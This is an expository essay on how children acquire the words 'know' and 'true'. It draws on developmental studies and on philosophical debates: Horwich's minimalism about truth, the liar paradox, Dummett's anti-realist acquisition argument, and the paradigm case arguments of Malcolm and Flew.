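Children start saying "know" at about two and a half. Jarvers's University of Munich dissertation reports that, in experiments, children can tell "know" from "think" only at around five. In Dudley's experiments, however, some children succeeded at three, and the Göttingen researchers found a difference in children's looking behavior at 27 months.

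Researchers disagree partly about what counts as using the word properly. Shatz and colleagues (1983), in a study that Dudley discusses, counted children as clearly talking about the mind only when they said things like "Before I thought this was a crocodile; now I know it's an alligator." Adults rarely say such things either. The researchers set aside "I don't know" as a stock phrase, though it made up 65 per cent of one child's uses of mental verbs at two and a half. Harris and colleagues (2017) found that children use this phrase before their third birthday much as adults do, to answer people who want information. A child who says it only when she lacks the answer has learned something about "know", even if she can't yet contrast it with "think".

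Kessler Shaw proposes a developmental explanation. She visited 12 two-year-olds and 11 three-year-olds at home, four times each over six months, and recorded them with their mothers. Using a theory by Katherine Nelson and Joan Lucariello, she distinguished three kinds of word use. In the first, the use depends on a familiar exchange, which she calls a language game, after Wittgenstein. In the second, the word stands for something in its own right. In the third, words form a system and get part of their meaning from their relations to one another. The two-year-olds first used "think" and "know" in different roles in language games. Each child used a verb in the first way before using it in the second, or started both at the same visit. Only one three-year-old showed any sign of the third.

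On this account, a two-year-old can say "I don't know" at the right moment because she knows what to do when someone asks her something. An experiment that makes her choose between "know" and "think" requires the system relating these verbs, which she doesn't have yet. So both sets of observations can be accurate. Dudley's results need not conflict with this, because the children in her study heard one clue at a time and never had to compare the verbs. But Kessler Shaw studied 23 children, so her study is better evidence for the order of the stages than for the ages at which children reach them.

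The experiments also differ in what they require of children. Matsui and Miura (2009), who studied how Japanese children understand expressions of certainty, distinguish tasks that require children to reflect on language from tasks that require only a spontaneous assessment of the speaker. They put Moore's box task in the second group and complain that researchers have not always acknowledged the difference. A child who follows the more reliable speaker may be unable to explain why that speaker's words were more reliable.

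### Whether children understand knowledge before belief

In *Knowledge Before Belief*, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2021) argued that children represent what others know before they represent what others believe. If knowing were believing with something added, such as being right, children would have to understand belief first. Phillips and colleagues also held that non-human primates keep track of what others know but not of what they believe, and that adults are quicker to judge what someone knows than what someone believes. They suggested that tracking knowledge helps people learn about the world from others.

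Suppose the girl watches her father put the rabbit in the basket while her mother is out of the room. She can treat her father as someone to ask and her mother as someone who can't help. For this she needs only one version of the facts and a sense of who is aware of them. To understand that her mother believes the rabbit is still under the bed, the girl also has to keep in mind a second version, which she rejects.

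Evidence that very young children understand false beliefs would weaken this argument. *False-belief understanding in 2.5-year-olds* (Scott, He and colleagues, 2012) reports such evidence from tasks that relied on children's spontaneous responses, including where they looked as they listened to a story. If this finding is right, children understand beliefs earlier than older experiments suggested.

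The older experiments may also have made belief seem harder for children to understand than it is. In ordinary conversation, "Where does Jill think the chocolate is?" can be a way to ask where the chocolate is, and a child who hears it that way will answer with the real location. Dudley notes that questions about what someone knows don't raise the same difficulty. Hearing people talk about thinking may also matter. According to Roby (2018), parents' use of words like "think" and "understand" predicts how well older children answer questions about false beliefs.

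It is also unclear what should count as understanding knowledge. A child who keeps track only of who has seen what can pick out her father as the person to ask, but she may not yet distinguish someone who knows where the rabbit is from someone who has guessed correctly. Phillips and colleagues maintain that children with this early ability do distinguish knowing from merely being right. If that turned out to be wrong, the ability would still be a useful start, but children would have much of the concept left to acquire.

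The order in which children learn "think" and "know" cannot settle the matter. In Dudley's experiments, three-year-olds did better with "doesn't think" than with "doesn't know", but Khemlani, citing earlier research, reports that children understand "know" first. The experiments behind these claims made different demands on children, so neither order is well established.

### Judging what is true

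Children react to false statements long before they can discuss truth. Koenig and Echols (2003) found that 16-month-olds looked longer at a person who gave familiar objects the wrong names than at one who named them correctly. By about two, children object aloud. Pea (1982) reported that children who see an apple and hear "This is a biscuit" reply "No, apple."

These reactions are hard to interpret, because someone who calls an apple a biscuit has both chosen the wrong word and said something false. The child may have noticed only that people don't call that thing a "biscuit". Mascaro and Morin (2015) go further in *Epistemology for Beginners*, arguing from work with two- to five-year-olds that children have the beginnings of a concept of falsity before any formal teaching. If so, they have a concept that the word "false" can express, as they may for "know".

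Older children can still seem bad at judging truth. Researchers in Toronto showed pictures to 48 children in three groups, with average ages of about four and a half, six and a half and eight and a half, and asked questions such as "Does the picture show that the apple is red?" All the groups did well, but when the sentence contained "not", only the oldest group answered correctly more often than chance. The younger children tended to say "No" when the picture showed a red apple and the sentence was "The apple is not green".

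The children had understood the sentences. When the researchers showed them two pictures and asked which one a negative sentence described, they almost always chose correctly. The researchers proposed that the children were agreeing with a speaker. In English, someone who agrees that the apple is not green says "No, it isn't." So "no" is the right way to agree with the sentence, even though it is the wrong answer when the question is whether the sentence matches the picture.

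In a second experiment, 48 four- and five-year-olds heard what a toy monkey had supposedly said about each picture. The monkey was learning to talk, and the children gave him a sticker if he had said it right. This time they did better than chance on every kind of sentence. The researchers concluded that young children can tell whether a speaker has said what he should, but have trouble judging the truth of a sentence apart from any speaker. But to decide whether the monkey deserved a sticker, the children had to compare what he said with the picture, which is most of what judging its truth involves. The first experiment may therefore show only that "yes" and "no" are confusing answers to negative sentences.

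There is much less evidence about the word "true" than about "know". Children can look longer, say "No, apple", choose pictures and hand out stickers without knowing the word. Donaldson and Lloyd (1974) trained children as young as three and a half to judge sentences "right" or "wrong", but people also use those words of behaviour and of ways of doing things. Courts in the United States often ask young witnesses about "truth" and "lie", but since lying is bad behaviour, a child might answer according to whether the speaker was naughty. None of this establishes when children begin to say "true" and "not true", or whether they first mean much more by "That's not true!" than by "No!"

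A test of whether children separate truth from agreement would need a case in which everyone agrees and everyone is wrong, as when the girl and her father both said, mistakenly, that the rabbit was under the bed. A child who understood "true" would say afterwards that what they had said wasn't true, although nobody had disagreed with it. In the Toronto experiments, the children could see the picture as they answered, so what they agreed with always matched what was true.

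## What a learner of "true" has to grasp

The girl could pass such a test with very little understanding of truth. She has to find out that the rabbit wasn't under the bed, but then she can tell, without checking anything else, that what she and her father said wasn't true. In *Truth*, the philosopher Paul Horwich (1998) argues that understanding the word "true" never takes much more than this.

### Accepting the equivalence schema

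On Horwich's view, a person understands "true" if everything else she does with the word is explained by her inclination to accept instances of the equivalence schema, "the claim that p is true if and only if p". She need not have heard of the schema, as long as she moves freely between "the rabbit is in the basket" and "it's true that the rabbit is in the basket", and does the same with any other statement she understands. Horwich calls this view *minimalism*, and Joseph Ulatowski and Cory Wright consider it arguably the dominant conception of truth today.

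Philosophers have traditionally expected there to be more to truth than the schema. Some have said that a true claim corresponds to reality, others that it fits into a coherent system of beliefs, and others that acting on it works. Horwich thinks careful versions of these ideas may well be correct, but that none of them explains why the schema holds. He contrasts "true" with "magnetic" and "diabetic" because scientists could discover what magnetism and diabetes are, whereas he thinks truth has no hidden nature to discover.

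If so, a child has little to discover. To learn "dog", she has to work out what dogs have in common. The claims that snow is white, that seven is odd and that Grandma is cross have nothing in common that she could see, but on Horwich's account she only has to notice that saying a claim is true goes with making the claim itself. Suppose one parent asks, "Is it true that Grandma's coming?" and the other answers, "Yes, she's coming on Sunday." A few exchanges like this would illustrate the pattern, and the child could follow it without knowing whether Grandma really was coming. After that, she can apply "true" or "not true" to each new statement she learns, without further lessons in the word.

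A word that only turned "it's raining" into "it's true that it's raining" would be useless. Horwich, developing a suggestion by W. V. Quine, says that people need "true" when they want to endorse a claim but can't state it. In his example, you trust Oscar's judgement about food, and Oscar has just said that eels are good, but you didn't quite hear him. You can't yet believe on his authority that eels are good, because you don't know that this is what he said. You can believe that what he said is true. If someone then tells you what it was, you can reason as follows:

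1. What Oscar said is true.
2. What Oscar said is the claim that eels are good.
3. So the claim that eels are good is true.
4. So eels are good.

The last step relies on the schema, and "Everything Grandma said is true" works in the same way. Without "true", a speaker who wanted to endorse everything Grandma said would need an endless list: if she said that eels are good, then eels are good; if she said that milk is white, then milk is white; and so on for every possible statement. With "true", one sentence is enough, and a listener can derive any item on the list from it. If everything Grandma said is true, and she said that milk is white, then the claim that milk is white is true, and so milk is white. A child who understands "everything" and accepts the schema could work this out the first time she heard such a sentence.

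Two simpler views of "true" cannot explain this reasoning. According to the *redundancy theory*, "it is true that snow is white" means exactly what "snow is white" means. According to P. F. Strawson, people who call a claim true are not describing it but doing something else, such as agreeing or conceding. The Toronto researchers suspected younger children of something similar, agreeing with a speaker when they should have been judging a sentence. Horwich objects that neither view explains how "what Oscar said is true" contributes to the argument about eels. People who say it do agree with Oscar, but they do so by describing his claim. A child who says "That's true!" only to side with someone has therefore not yet learned the word. She would show she had learned it by drawing the right conclusions from "Everything Grandma told you is true".

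The philosopher Anil Gupta has pointed out gaps in Horwich's account. For example, the phrase "is true and one plus one is two" fits the schema as well as "is true" does. Horwich answers that people also infer from the longer phrase that one plus one is two, an inference the schema doesn't explain. So a learner means *true* by a word only if the basic pattern in her use of it is the schema and nothing more.

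Someone might accept that "if it's snowing, then it's snowing" is true, that "if it's raining, then it's raining" is true, and so on, one statement at a time. Gupta's other point is that it doesn't follow by logic alone that *every* statement of this form is true. Horwich fills this gap with a rule that a person who is disposed to accept of each claim that it has some feature may conclude that all claims have it. The rule is plausible, but it means a learner needs slightly more than the schema.

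### Truth as an aim

In a 1959 paper, also called "Truth", the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett argued that the redundancy theory leaves out an essential fact about truth, which is that people who make statements aim to make true ones. Horwich acknowledges that the same objection applies to minimalism. Dummett compared truth with winning a game. Someone who memorised which final positions in chess count as wins for White, without realising that White is trying to reach them, would not know what winning is. Similarly, a person could learn which statements to call true without realising that speakers aim at truth.

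Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) explains how Dummett used this idea against Strawson, who held that a statement about something that doesn't exist is neither true nor false. Suppose a man with no children says, "My son is a doctor." If the point of making a statement is to say something true, he has failed, and Dummett thought we should count this failure as one way of saying something false.

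Horwich replies that an account of truth only has to help explain why people want truth, and need not include the wanting itself. Suppose you want to escape from someone, and you believe that you will escape if you run. That belief will make you run, and running will get you what you want if it does let you escape. So you have a reason to want the belief to match what will happen if you run, and you have the same kind of reason for every other belief about the results of your actions. The schema lets you combine all these wishes into the single wish that such beliefs be true. Since you derive these beliefs from your other beliefs, you have reason to want the other beliefs to be true as well.

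This explains why people want true beliefs, and the explanation extends easily to what they hear from others. The girl wants the rabbit to be in the basket if her father says it is, because that's where she is going to look. It explains less well why speakers should aim at truth, since a lie sometimes serves a speaker better. Horwich could answer that why speakers should aim at truth is a question about making statements, not about truth, and his view allows him to draw on theories of things other than truth.

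The dispute is then partly about where the meaning of "true" ends and the practice of making statements begins. A learner needs to grasp both. Someone who accepted every instance of the schema but thought people made statements only to pass the time would not understand why "That isn't true!" is an objection. But a child who asks where things are, and minds when the answer is wrong, has already learned this from conversation in general and needs no separate lesson when she learns "true".

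### The liar sentence

A learner who accepts *every* instance of the schema runs into a contradiction. Suppose someone writes on a blank card, "The claim on this card is not true." Call that claim L. Since L is the claim on the card, L is the claim that L is not true. The schema has this instance:

The claim that L is not true is true if and only if L is not true.

The words "the claim that L is not true" describe L itself, so the learner can replace them with "L":

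L is true if and only if L is not true.

Suppose L is true. Then, by this last statement, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition. So L is not true. But then, by the same statement, L is true. From the schema and a little ordinary logic, she has shown that L is both true and not true.

Horwich considers four ways to avoid the contradiction. The learner could give up one of the logical steps that lead to it, but she relies on the same steps everywhere else. She could follow the logician Alfred Tarski and refuse to apply "true" to claims about truth. Horwich thinks this excludes too much, and it would stop her from saying "It's true that everything Grandma said was true", which seems harmless.

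She could also deny that the sentence on the card expresses any claim. Horwich answers that a person can believe that the claim fitting some description isn't true, whatever that claim turns out to be. For example, a teacher who thinks she is in Room 11 might write on the board, "The claim on the board in Room 12 is not true." If she is actually in Room 12, and hers is the only sentence on the board, then by bad luck she has written a liar sentence. But she surely believes something, and her sentence expresses it.

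Horwich therefore chooses the fourth option and says that the schema has exceptions. He leaves others to work out exactly which instances to exclude, but says that the exclusions must prevent contradictions of this kind and should be as few and as simple to specify as possible. Zhang and Horsten (2023) accordingly describe his theory as a collection of "unproblematic" instances. Gupta objected that if Oscar has asserted L, a listener can no longer recover everything he said from "everything Oscar said is true". Horwich replies that such cases are too rare to make "true" much less useful.

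Saul Kripke's 1975 theory had already offered a way to pick out the exceptions, which he introduced by imagining someone learning the word. The learner may call a statement true when she is entitled to assert it, and false when she is entitled to deny it. She starts with statements that don't contain "true", such as "the rabbit is in the basket". Once she has judged some of these, she can judge statements about them, such as "something Grandma said is true", and then statements about those. She can never judge L, because she would need to have judged it already. L is therefore neither true nor false. The difficulty returns if she adds that L is not true, because L is the statement that L is not true. Kripke accepted that nobody could say this in the language his theory describes.

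Horwich includes the exceptions in his theory of truth, but suggests that his account of what people *mean* by "true" may not need any. People who understand the word may be inclined to accept even the instance for L, and decline to accept it only when they see that it leads to a contradiction. He adds that without this inclination, they might not find liar sentences paradoxical.

This complicates the claim that children learn when to apply "true" from how other people use it. If they learn to accept the schema without exception, the practice they have learned is inconsistent. People could follow such a practice for a long time without trouble, just as they could play a board game for years before noticing that its rules both require and forbid the same move in some rare position. Alternatively, correct use may have always had exceptions that no ordinary speaker has put into words. Everyday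 conversation offers little evidence either way, because people rarely apply "true" to claims like L. Someone who gives a consistent account of the word may therefore be improving the practice rather than describing it.

### Dummett's argument from learning

Dummett's 1959 paper also contains an early version of a more ambitious argument, about claims that nobody could ever check. His example is the claim that Jones, a man now dead who never faced danger, was brave. Nothing Jones did could have shown whether he was, and it is too late to test him.

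A *realist*, in Dummett's sense, holds that to understand a statement is to know what would make it true, and that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever find out. An *anti-realist* denies that a statement can be true if there is no possible way to check it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that Dummett treated the dispute separately for each subject, so someone could be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past.

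Florida State University's *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* sets out the two positions on bravery. The realist says that brave behaviour results from being brave and is the best evidence of it. On this view, Jones either was or wasn't brave, even though we can't tell which. The anti-realist agrees that people who do brave things are brave, but sees no reason to assume that there is a fact about whether Jones was.

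Dummett's *acquisition argument* for anti-realism has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People learn what statements mean from the use that others make of them.
2. That use shows a learner only how speakers respond to circumstances that they can recognise.
3. So it can teach her only what it is for recognisable circumstances to obtain.
4. If a statement were true but nobody could ever recognise this, its truth would not be a recognisable circumstance.
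5. So nobody could learn from use what it would be for a statement to be true in that way.

A child might learn "brave" by hearing people apply it to a firefighter, or to a boy who holds still for an injection. Other people could see what each of them did. The anti-realist asks how such cases could have taught her what it would mean for a man to be brave if nothing could ever show that he was.

She could not learn this from a description either. Crispin Wright, a philosopher who did much to develop Dummett's arguments, points out that the best description of the situation is the very statement whose meaning is in question. McGlynn's *Acquisition and Compositionality* (2006) quotes him calling this "a pleasantly simple line of argument".

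Anti-realists can still accept that "Jones was brave" is meaningful. *The reality of the past* (2022), a lecture handout, says that Dummett's anti-realist considers such statements meaningless, but Slade's *Anti-Realism* (1982) says that anti-realists differ on this point from the logical positivists, who rejected untestable statements as meaningless. Wright agrees that anti-realists should admit that people understand such statements. Anti-realists disagree with realists about what that understanding consists in.

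### Understanding new sentences from known parts

People constantly understand sentences they have never heard before. A child who has learned "brave", knows how names work and can talk about the past will understand "Jones was brave", although she never met Jones. A realist can therefore say that she works out what would make the statement true from its words and the way they fit together. Wright accepted this answer to the acquisition argument, at least to a strong form of it, and so did another philosopher, Bob Hale.

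McGlynn, who quotes both of them, asks why they conceded so much. He agrees that a child can understand "Jones was brave" by understanding its parts. But Dummett asked how she could form the idea that it could be true without anyone being able to tell. Anti-realists also think she understands the sentence, so her understanding doesn't show that she has this further idea.

In his half of Scruton and Wright's *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976), Roger Scruton argues that a learner can't get the meaning of a sentence from its structure alone. He imagines a language with ordinary logical words but nonsense descriptive words, like "borogove" and "mimsy". You could work out that "all borogoves are mimsy" is true if and only if everything that is a borogove is mimsy, and still have no idea what it meant. To understand the basic descriptive words, you need some practical knowledge of when people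 would apply them.

The question about Jones therefore depends largely on how the child has learned "brave". If she has learned it as a word for people who behave in a certain way in danger, nothing she has learned determines whether it applies to Jones. If she has learned it as a word for a trait that makes people behave that way, she can suppose that Jones had the trait but never had occasion to show it. People think this way about many things. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, though someone could still examine the glass, and nobody can now examine Jones. The firefighter and the boy with the injection fit both meanings, so the realist needs some further reason to think that the child has learned the second.

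### Memory and lost evidence

Statements about the past make a better case for the realist, because somebody could often have checked them at the time. If "The rabbit is in the basket" is true today, then "The rabbit was in the basket yesterday" will be true tomorrow. Dummett called such connections *truth-value links*. In his 1969 article "The Reality of the Past", he imagined a realist arguing that a child who grasps these links can understand how a statement could be true without any evidence. She knows what it is for the rabbit to be in the basket, and she knows that if it is there now, it will be true tomorrow that it was there. It would still be true if everyone had forgotten by then and no trace remained.

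According to the lecture handout, Dummett's anti-realist replies that the child learned to talk about the past when she remembered something or had other evidence of it, so the only notion of truth she could have acquired for such statements is justification by evidence. The anti-realist doesn't deny the links. The child can see the rabbit today, so she is justified in saying that it will be true tomorrow that the rabbit was in the basket. But if all the evidence has gone by tomorrow, she will have to judge by what she has then, and she will have no grounds for calling the statement true. The anti-realist thinks the realist's mistake is trying to view both days from outside time.

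This position is consistent, but it is hard to accept when someone can foresee that evidence will disappear. Florida State University's guide gives the example of Winston Smith in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who has evidence that his colleague Syme exists and that the ruling Party will erase every trace of Syme. The guide suggests that this may be more awkward for anti-realists than the cases Dummett discussed, because Smith can recognise both facts before the evidence disappears. He seems to understand what it would be for Syme to have existed and for no evidence of it to remain.

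In a 1978 reply to Dummett's article, John McDowell defended a form of realism that doesn't depend on the links. He rejected the assumption that a learner only ever encounters present evidence of past events. When the father remembers putting the rabbit in the basket, he is aware of what happened and doesn't have to infer it from a present clue. So a child learning the past tense is sometimes aware of the circumstances that make past-tense statements true. She learns from these occasions what kind of circumstances they are, and can then suppose that circumstances of the same kind obtained in cases nobody remembers.

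An anti-realist will resist the last step, because people's ability to recognise some past events doesn't show that a learner can make sense of events nobody could recognise. But it would also be odd if the child had the idea of the rabbit having been in the basket when somebody remembered it, but lacked that idea when nobody did. McDowell's reply therefore gives the realist a reasonable account of how a child could learn to think about the forgotten past.

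It is harder to apply to Jones. The truth-value links connect a later statement with something that people could once observe, but Jones never did anything brave or cowardly. On McDowell's approach, the realist would have to say that people can see courage in what others do, without inferring it from their behaviour, and that a child who has seen it can suppose that Jones had it too. She would then be extending what she saw to a different person as well as a different time, and this again assumes that "brave" names a trait that someone can have without ever showing it.

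### What a learner can observe

The second premise describes a learner who sees people accept a statement in some recognisable circumstances and reject it in others, but real conversation contains much more. The girl's father told her that she knew where the rabbit was and later retracted this, so she could see that the rabbit's location had not depended on what either of them could tell at the time. People also argue about questions they don't expect to settle, and say things like "We'll never know what really happened."

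The anti-realist can reply that the father and daughter did find the rabbit in the end. Their conversation shows that a claim can be true before anyone has evidence for it, which is less than the realist needs. "We'll never know" is harder to explain away, because people who say it treat the question as having an answer they cannot reach. A child can learn to talk this way too. Dummett was prepared to call some of our habits of speech and reasoning unjustified, but that is a different objection from saying that nobody could learn them.

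Complex sentences also give a learner evidence that truth differs from justification. Adding "not" shows that "Jones was brave" means more than "we are justified in saying that Jones was brave." We are *not* justified in saying that Jones was brave, but this gives us no reason to say that he was not brave. "If" has a similar effect. In the handout's example, a person with no idea whether Kant cried on 1 January 1800 can still agree that if he cried, he made some sounds. Vignolo (2010) explains in *Meaning, Classical Logic and Semantic Realism* that Dummett himself thought we need a notion of truth to account for such sentences. Dummett distinguished what a speaker is entitled to say from what it is objectively correct to say, but he maintained that people must in principle be able to recognise when a statement is objectively correct.

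An anti-realist account of "not" is hard to give. Dummett's model was *intuitionism*, a view of mathematics on which a statement is true only if there is a proof of it. An intuitionist may deny a statement after proving that nobody could prove it. Wright, in *Dummett and Revisionism*, considers extending this rule to ordinary statements, so that people could deny a statement whenever they had shown that no investigation would ever justify it. No investigation could ever justify saying that Jones was brave or that he was a coward, so the rule would allow us to say that he was neither. Wright doubts that anti-realists have good reason to adopt the rule.

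People also say that Jones must have been either brave or not brave. Wright argues that someone can accept an "or" statement like this without thinking that either half is true, so accepting it doesn't commit them to the realist view that one half is true even though nobody could find out which. Suppose a novelist writes that a character has either a brother or a sister and never decides which. A reader can truly say that the character has a brother or a sister, although neither half is true. Conversely, Wright cites McDowell's point that someone can allow for undetectable truths without claiming that every statement is either true or false. So a child who learns to say "either he was or he wasn't" may not have learned to think of truth as the realist does.

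Scruton questions whether a learner could check any statement without relying on claims that go further than she can check. To find out whether all the men in a room are over six feet tall, she must pick out the men from their surroundings before she can measure them. Scruton argues that in doing so she relies on general laws about how men and other things behave, which nobody could check in every case. If he is right, learners cannot start with a set of purely checkable statements and add the others later.

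The first premise is also open to doubt if children have concepts before they have the words for them, as many psychologists assume. A child may already think that the rabbit is somewhere, whether or not anyone will ever find it. She would then only have to connect the word "true" with this thought, not learn the thought from how other people use the word. An anti-realist will ask what shows that she thinks this, rather than only that someone who looked hard enough would find the rabbit.

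### A limit on learning or a limit on truth

That question is no longer about how she learned anything. Wright thinks any force left in the acquisition argument depends on a second argument, about how people show that they understand a statement. Slade, who defends anti-realism, also gives priority to this second argument and denies that the facts about learning independently support the same conclusion.

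In Vignolo's reconstruction, the *manifestation argument* begins with three assumptions. The first is the realist's view that understanding a statement is knowing what would make it true. The second is that this knowledge consists in being able to recognise, when suitably placed, whether the statement is true. The third is that some statements may be true although nobody could recognise that they are. Together these imply that a person who understands "Jones was brave" has an ability she might never be able to exercise, however well placed she was. Vignolo, following Dummett, calls this absurd, since nobody is able to do what cannot be done. Dummett concluded that the realist's account of understanding is wrong.

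Realists can reject the second assumption by saying that a person's understanding is an inner state that explains what she says, and that her behaviour is evidence of this state but not the whole of it. Strawson held that a realist conception of truth guides what rational speakers do. In *Strawson on Anti-Realism*, Wright (1979) asks how a conception of something that may be impossible to check could consist entirely in responding to circumstances that people can recognise, and assumes that it could not. He treats what a person knows when she understands a sentence as a separate question from how she behaves. In *Anti-realist semantics*, Wright (1982) describes the anti-realist's alternative, that understanding is a practical skill at telling when a statement is warranted. Which view is right depends on whether understanding can include anything that a person's behaviour could never fully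 show.

If the manifestation argument succeeds, it shows that understanding a statement does not consist in knowing what would make it true in the realist's sense. It does not directly show that there are no undetectable truths. Vignolo points out that to reach a conclusion about truth itself, Dummett must also assume that any account of meaning has to use some notion of truth. On that assumption, if the realist's notion does not help explain meaning, we must replace it with one that does. Horwich rejects the assumption. He explains the meanings of words by the basic patterns in how people use them, without mentioning truth, and then introduces "true" through the schema. He can therefore accept that people show what they understand by what they do, and still hold that there could be infinitely many stars without anyone being able to discover it.

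On Horwich's account, then, a child can learn "true" without learning anything about undetectable truth. The schema implies only that the claim that Jones was brave is true if and only if Jones was brave. Anti-realists can agree, and Wright notes that even intuitionists accept the inference between a statement and the claim that it is true, in both directions. If the child wonders whether Jones was brave, she can also wonder whether it is true that he was. Whether the question must have an answer depends on the meanings of "brave", "or" and "not".

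In his last official lecture as a professor at Oxford, in 1992, Dummett said that he had seen his argument as a way of asking how far a certain line of reasoning could go. He thought it implausible that this reasoning would lead nowhere, and almost as implausible that it would hold for every kind of statement.

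## Whether the cases used to teach "know" must be cases of knowledge

Dummett used facts about learning to argue for a limit on truth, and Norman Malcolm used them in a 1942 essay, "Moore and Ordinary Language", to argue against scepticism. A *sceptic* about knowledge says that nobody ever knows anything about the physical world, usually because a person could have all the same experiences in a dream. When the girl is holding her rabbit and her father says "Now you know where it is", sceptics think he is wrong, and they would think the same about any other child and rabbit. If they are right, everyone who ever taught a child "know" by applying it to someone was applying it falsely, which Malcolm thought was impossible.

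Philosophers call this kind of reply a *paradigm case argument*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* illustrates it with an imaginary sceptic who denies that anyone ever sees a person. The sceptic argues that in the street we see only faces and hands, because clothes cover the rest. If people undressed, we would see only the side facing us, and if someone opened them up, we would be looking at a corpse. The reply is that English speakers call looking at a clothed, intact person "seeing a person". A teacher who shows a learner a picture of someone and asks "What do you see?" will accept the answer "a person". Since the sceptic agrees about what is visible, he can only dispute what to call it.

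### Malcolm's version

Malcolm listed twelve philosophical claims that he thought went against ordinary language, among them that time is unreal and that we never know for certain that any statement about material things is true. Parker Ryan (2010), in *Reconsidering Ordinary Language Philosophy*, quotes the answer Malcolm wrote on behalf of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, that both of us know for certain that there are several chairs in this room, and that it would be absurd to suggest we only believe it. (Moore himself rejected Malcolm's interpretation of his philosophy, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*.) Murphy (2021) quotes a related remark, crediting it to Moore, about a child who calls it "highly probable" that there are chairs in front of him: "we should smile, and correct his language". The child can see the chairs as well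 as the adults can, and his mistake is in the words he chose.

Malcolm's argument applies to words whose meaning, he said, "must be shown and cannot be explained". Colour words are the usual example, since a learner can't fully understand "yellow" without being shown something yellow. Malcolm thought the same of "after", "above" and "to the left of". A philosopher who says that time is unreal is denying, among other things, that anything ever happens after anything else. To mean this, he has to understand "after", which he could have learned only from cases of one thing happening after another. So there have been such cases, and his claim is false.

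For "I know there is a chair here", the argument would run:

1. Sceptics who deny that anyone knows this understand the word "know".
2. People can come to understand "know" only by meeting actual cases of knowing.
3. So there have been actual cases of knowing.
4. These include the ordinary cases by which people teach the word, such as someone sitting on a chair in a well-lit room and saying "I know there is a chair here".
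5. So people sometimes know that there is a chair.

Sceptics could deny that they understand "know" and say it makes no more sense than "round square". Malcolm answered that no expression people use to describe things is self-contradictory, which he considered a tautology. People use "I know for certain" to describe someone's relation to a chair or a pot of carrots, and a self-contradictory expression could not describe anything, truly or falsely.

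The liar sentence makes this less obvious than Malcolm supposed, because people use "true" successfully even if the equivalence schema leads to a contradiction, and "know" might have a similar fault. But the liar sentence is no reason to stop saying it is true that snow is white, so sceptics would also have to show that the fault in "know" affects ordinary remarks about chairs.

The claim that people can learn "know" only from actual cases of knowledge is harder to defend. Someone who already had the words "right", "sure" and "reason" could start with a rough definition: to know something is to be right about it for a good reason. She might need examples to learn those words, but a sceptic about knowledge can accept that there are examples of people being right. Also, nobody shows a child knowledge the way they show her something yellow. The students who watched silent clips of mothers saying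 "know" could not tell that this was the word, even though they already had the concept.

### Miracles, spies and stories

Malcolm himself made an exception for "ghost", which people understand although there are no ghosts. Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, thought there were too many such words for the argument to survive. He said "miracle" might have acquired its meaning from a definition (for instance, an event that science could not explain even in principle), from descriptions of imaginary cases (such as the sun standing still for an hour), or from someone pointing to actual events. Only the last would guarantee that miracles have happened. If every meaningful word had to get its meaning that way, Watkins said, one could prove the existence of miracles and of nearly everything else named in the dictionary. He compared this to St Anselm's attempt to prove God's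 existence from the idea of God.

People learn "miracle" partly from myths and stories, and they can learn "know" from stories too. Suppose the father reads his daughter a book in which a mouse named Pip sees the cat hide behind a curtain while the other mice are asleep. "Only Pip knows where the cat is," he reads. Pip and the cat aren't real, but the contrast between Pip and the sleeping mice is as clear as it would be in life. Children may well usually hear "know" applied to real people before they can follow such a story, but Malcolm needed to show that they could not learn the word in any other way.

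Real applications of "know" can also teach the word when they are false, as the father's first "you know where it is" did once he took it back.

Watkins's other example, "spy", is closer to "know". Spies try not to look like spies, so one could hardly teach the word by pointing at some. The obvious examples are people convicted of spying, but any of them might be innocent. Conceivably, the courts have been wrong every time and there has never been a spy. Knowing isn't visible either. Before anyone looked under the bed, the girl seemed exactly like a child who knew where her rabbit was.

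One difference is that a lawyer who doubts a conviction for spying can look for forged documents or a lying witness, but nobody can investigate in this way whether all experience is a dream. Sceptics conclude that their problem is unusually deep. Malcolm concluded that sceptics agree with everyone else about the facts and dispute only what words to use for them.

### Flew's version

The philosopher Antony Flew applied the argument to free will in the 1950s. His example was a man who, under no social pressure, marries the woman he wants to marry. At first Flew said, as Malcolm might have, that people *must* ultimately explain "of his own free will" by means of such cases. By 1957 he claimed only that they *can*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even this does not show that there are free actions, because a teacher could explain the phrase with an imaginary bridegroom.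 In 1982 Flew therefore separated the argument into a claim that certain cases occur and a claim about what to call them. Applied to the chair, it becomes:

1. As a plain matter of fact, people sometimes sit on a chair in good light, seeing and touching it, with no reason to suspect a trick.
2. These are paradigm cases of knowing that there is a chair.
3. So people sometimes know that there is a chair.

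This version no longer depends on how anyone learned the word, so picture books and definitions don't count against it. Facts about teaching matter only as evidence that these are paradigm cases, since people use them to explain "know" and ordinarily apply the word to them. This version also explains why the proof of miracles fails. People would certainly call it a miracle if water turned into wine, but they are far from agreeing that this has ever happened.

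Watkins had tried to block this move with a dilemma. He argued that cases like the chair either define "know" or merely illustrate it. If they define it, "people in such cases know" is a tautology. Watkins gave the example of Susan Stebbing, who insisted, against the physicist Arthur Eddington, that desks are solid. If "solid" means "of the consistency of such things as desks", she told him nothing. If the cases merely illustrate the word, someone may discover that they were bad illustrations, and the argument with the sceptic can continue.

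The first half of the dilemma is a weaker objection than Watkins thought. Even if it is a tautology that people who sit on chairs in good light, and so on, know that the chairs are there, Flew's conclusion also depends on there being such people, which is not a tautology. The second half is more serious, because an example can look convincing and still lack something that the word requires.

### What teachers pass on besides examples

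A. J. Ayer, Ernest Gellner and John Passmore made this objection in the late 1950s and early 1960s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought people often teach a word by cases and criteria together. In a superstitious society, parents might explain "miracle" by telling a child about the leader's sudden recovery from a grave illness. The recovery happened, but the parents call it a miracle because they assume a spirit caused it. If no spirit did, their example is not a miracle. Passmore thought "free will" was like this. He said people have learned that a free action comes from an uncaused act of will, and Flew's happy bridegroom may not satisfy that criterion.

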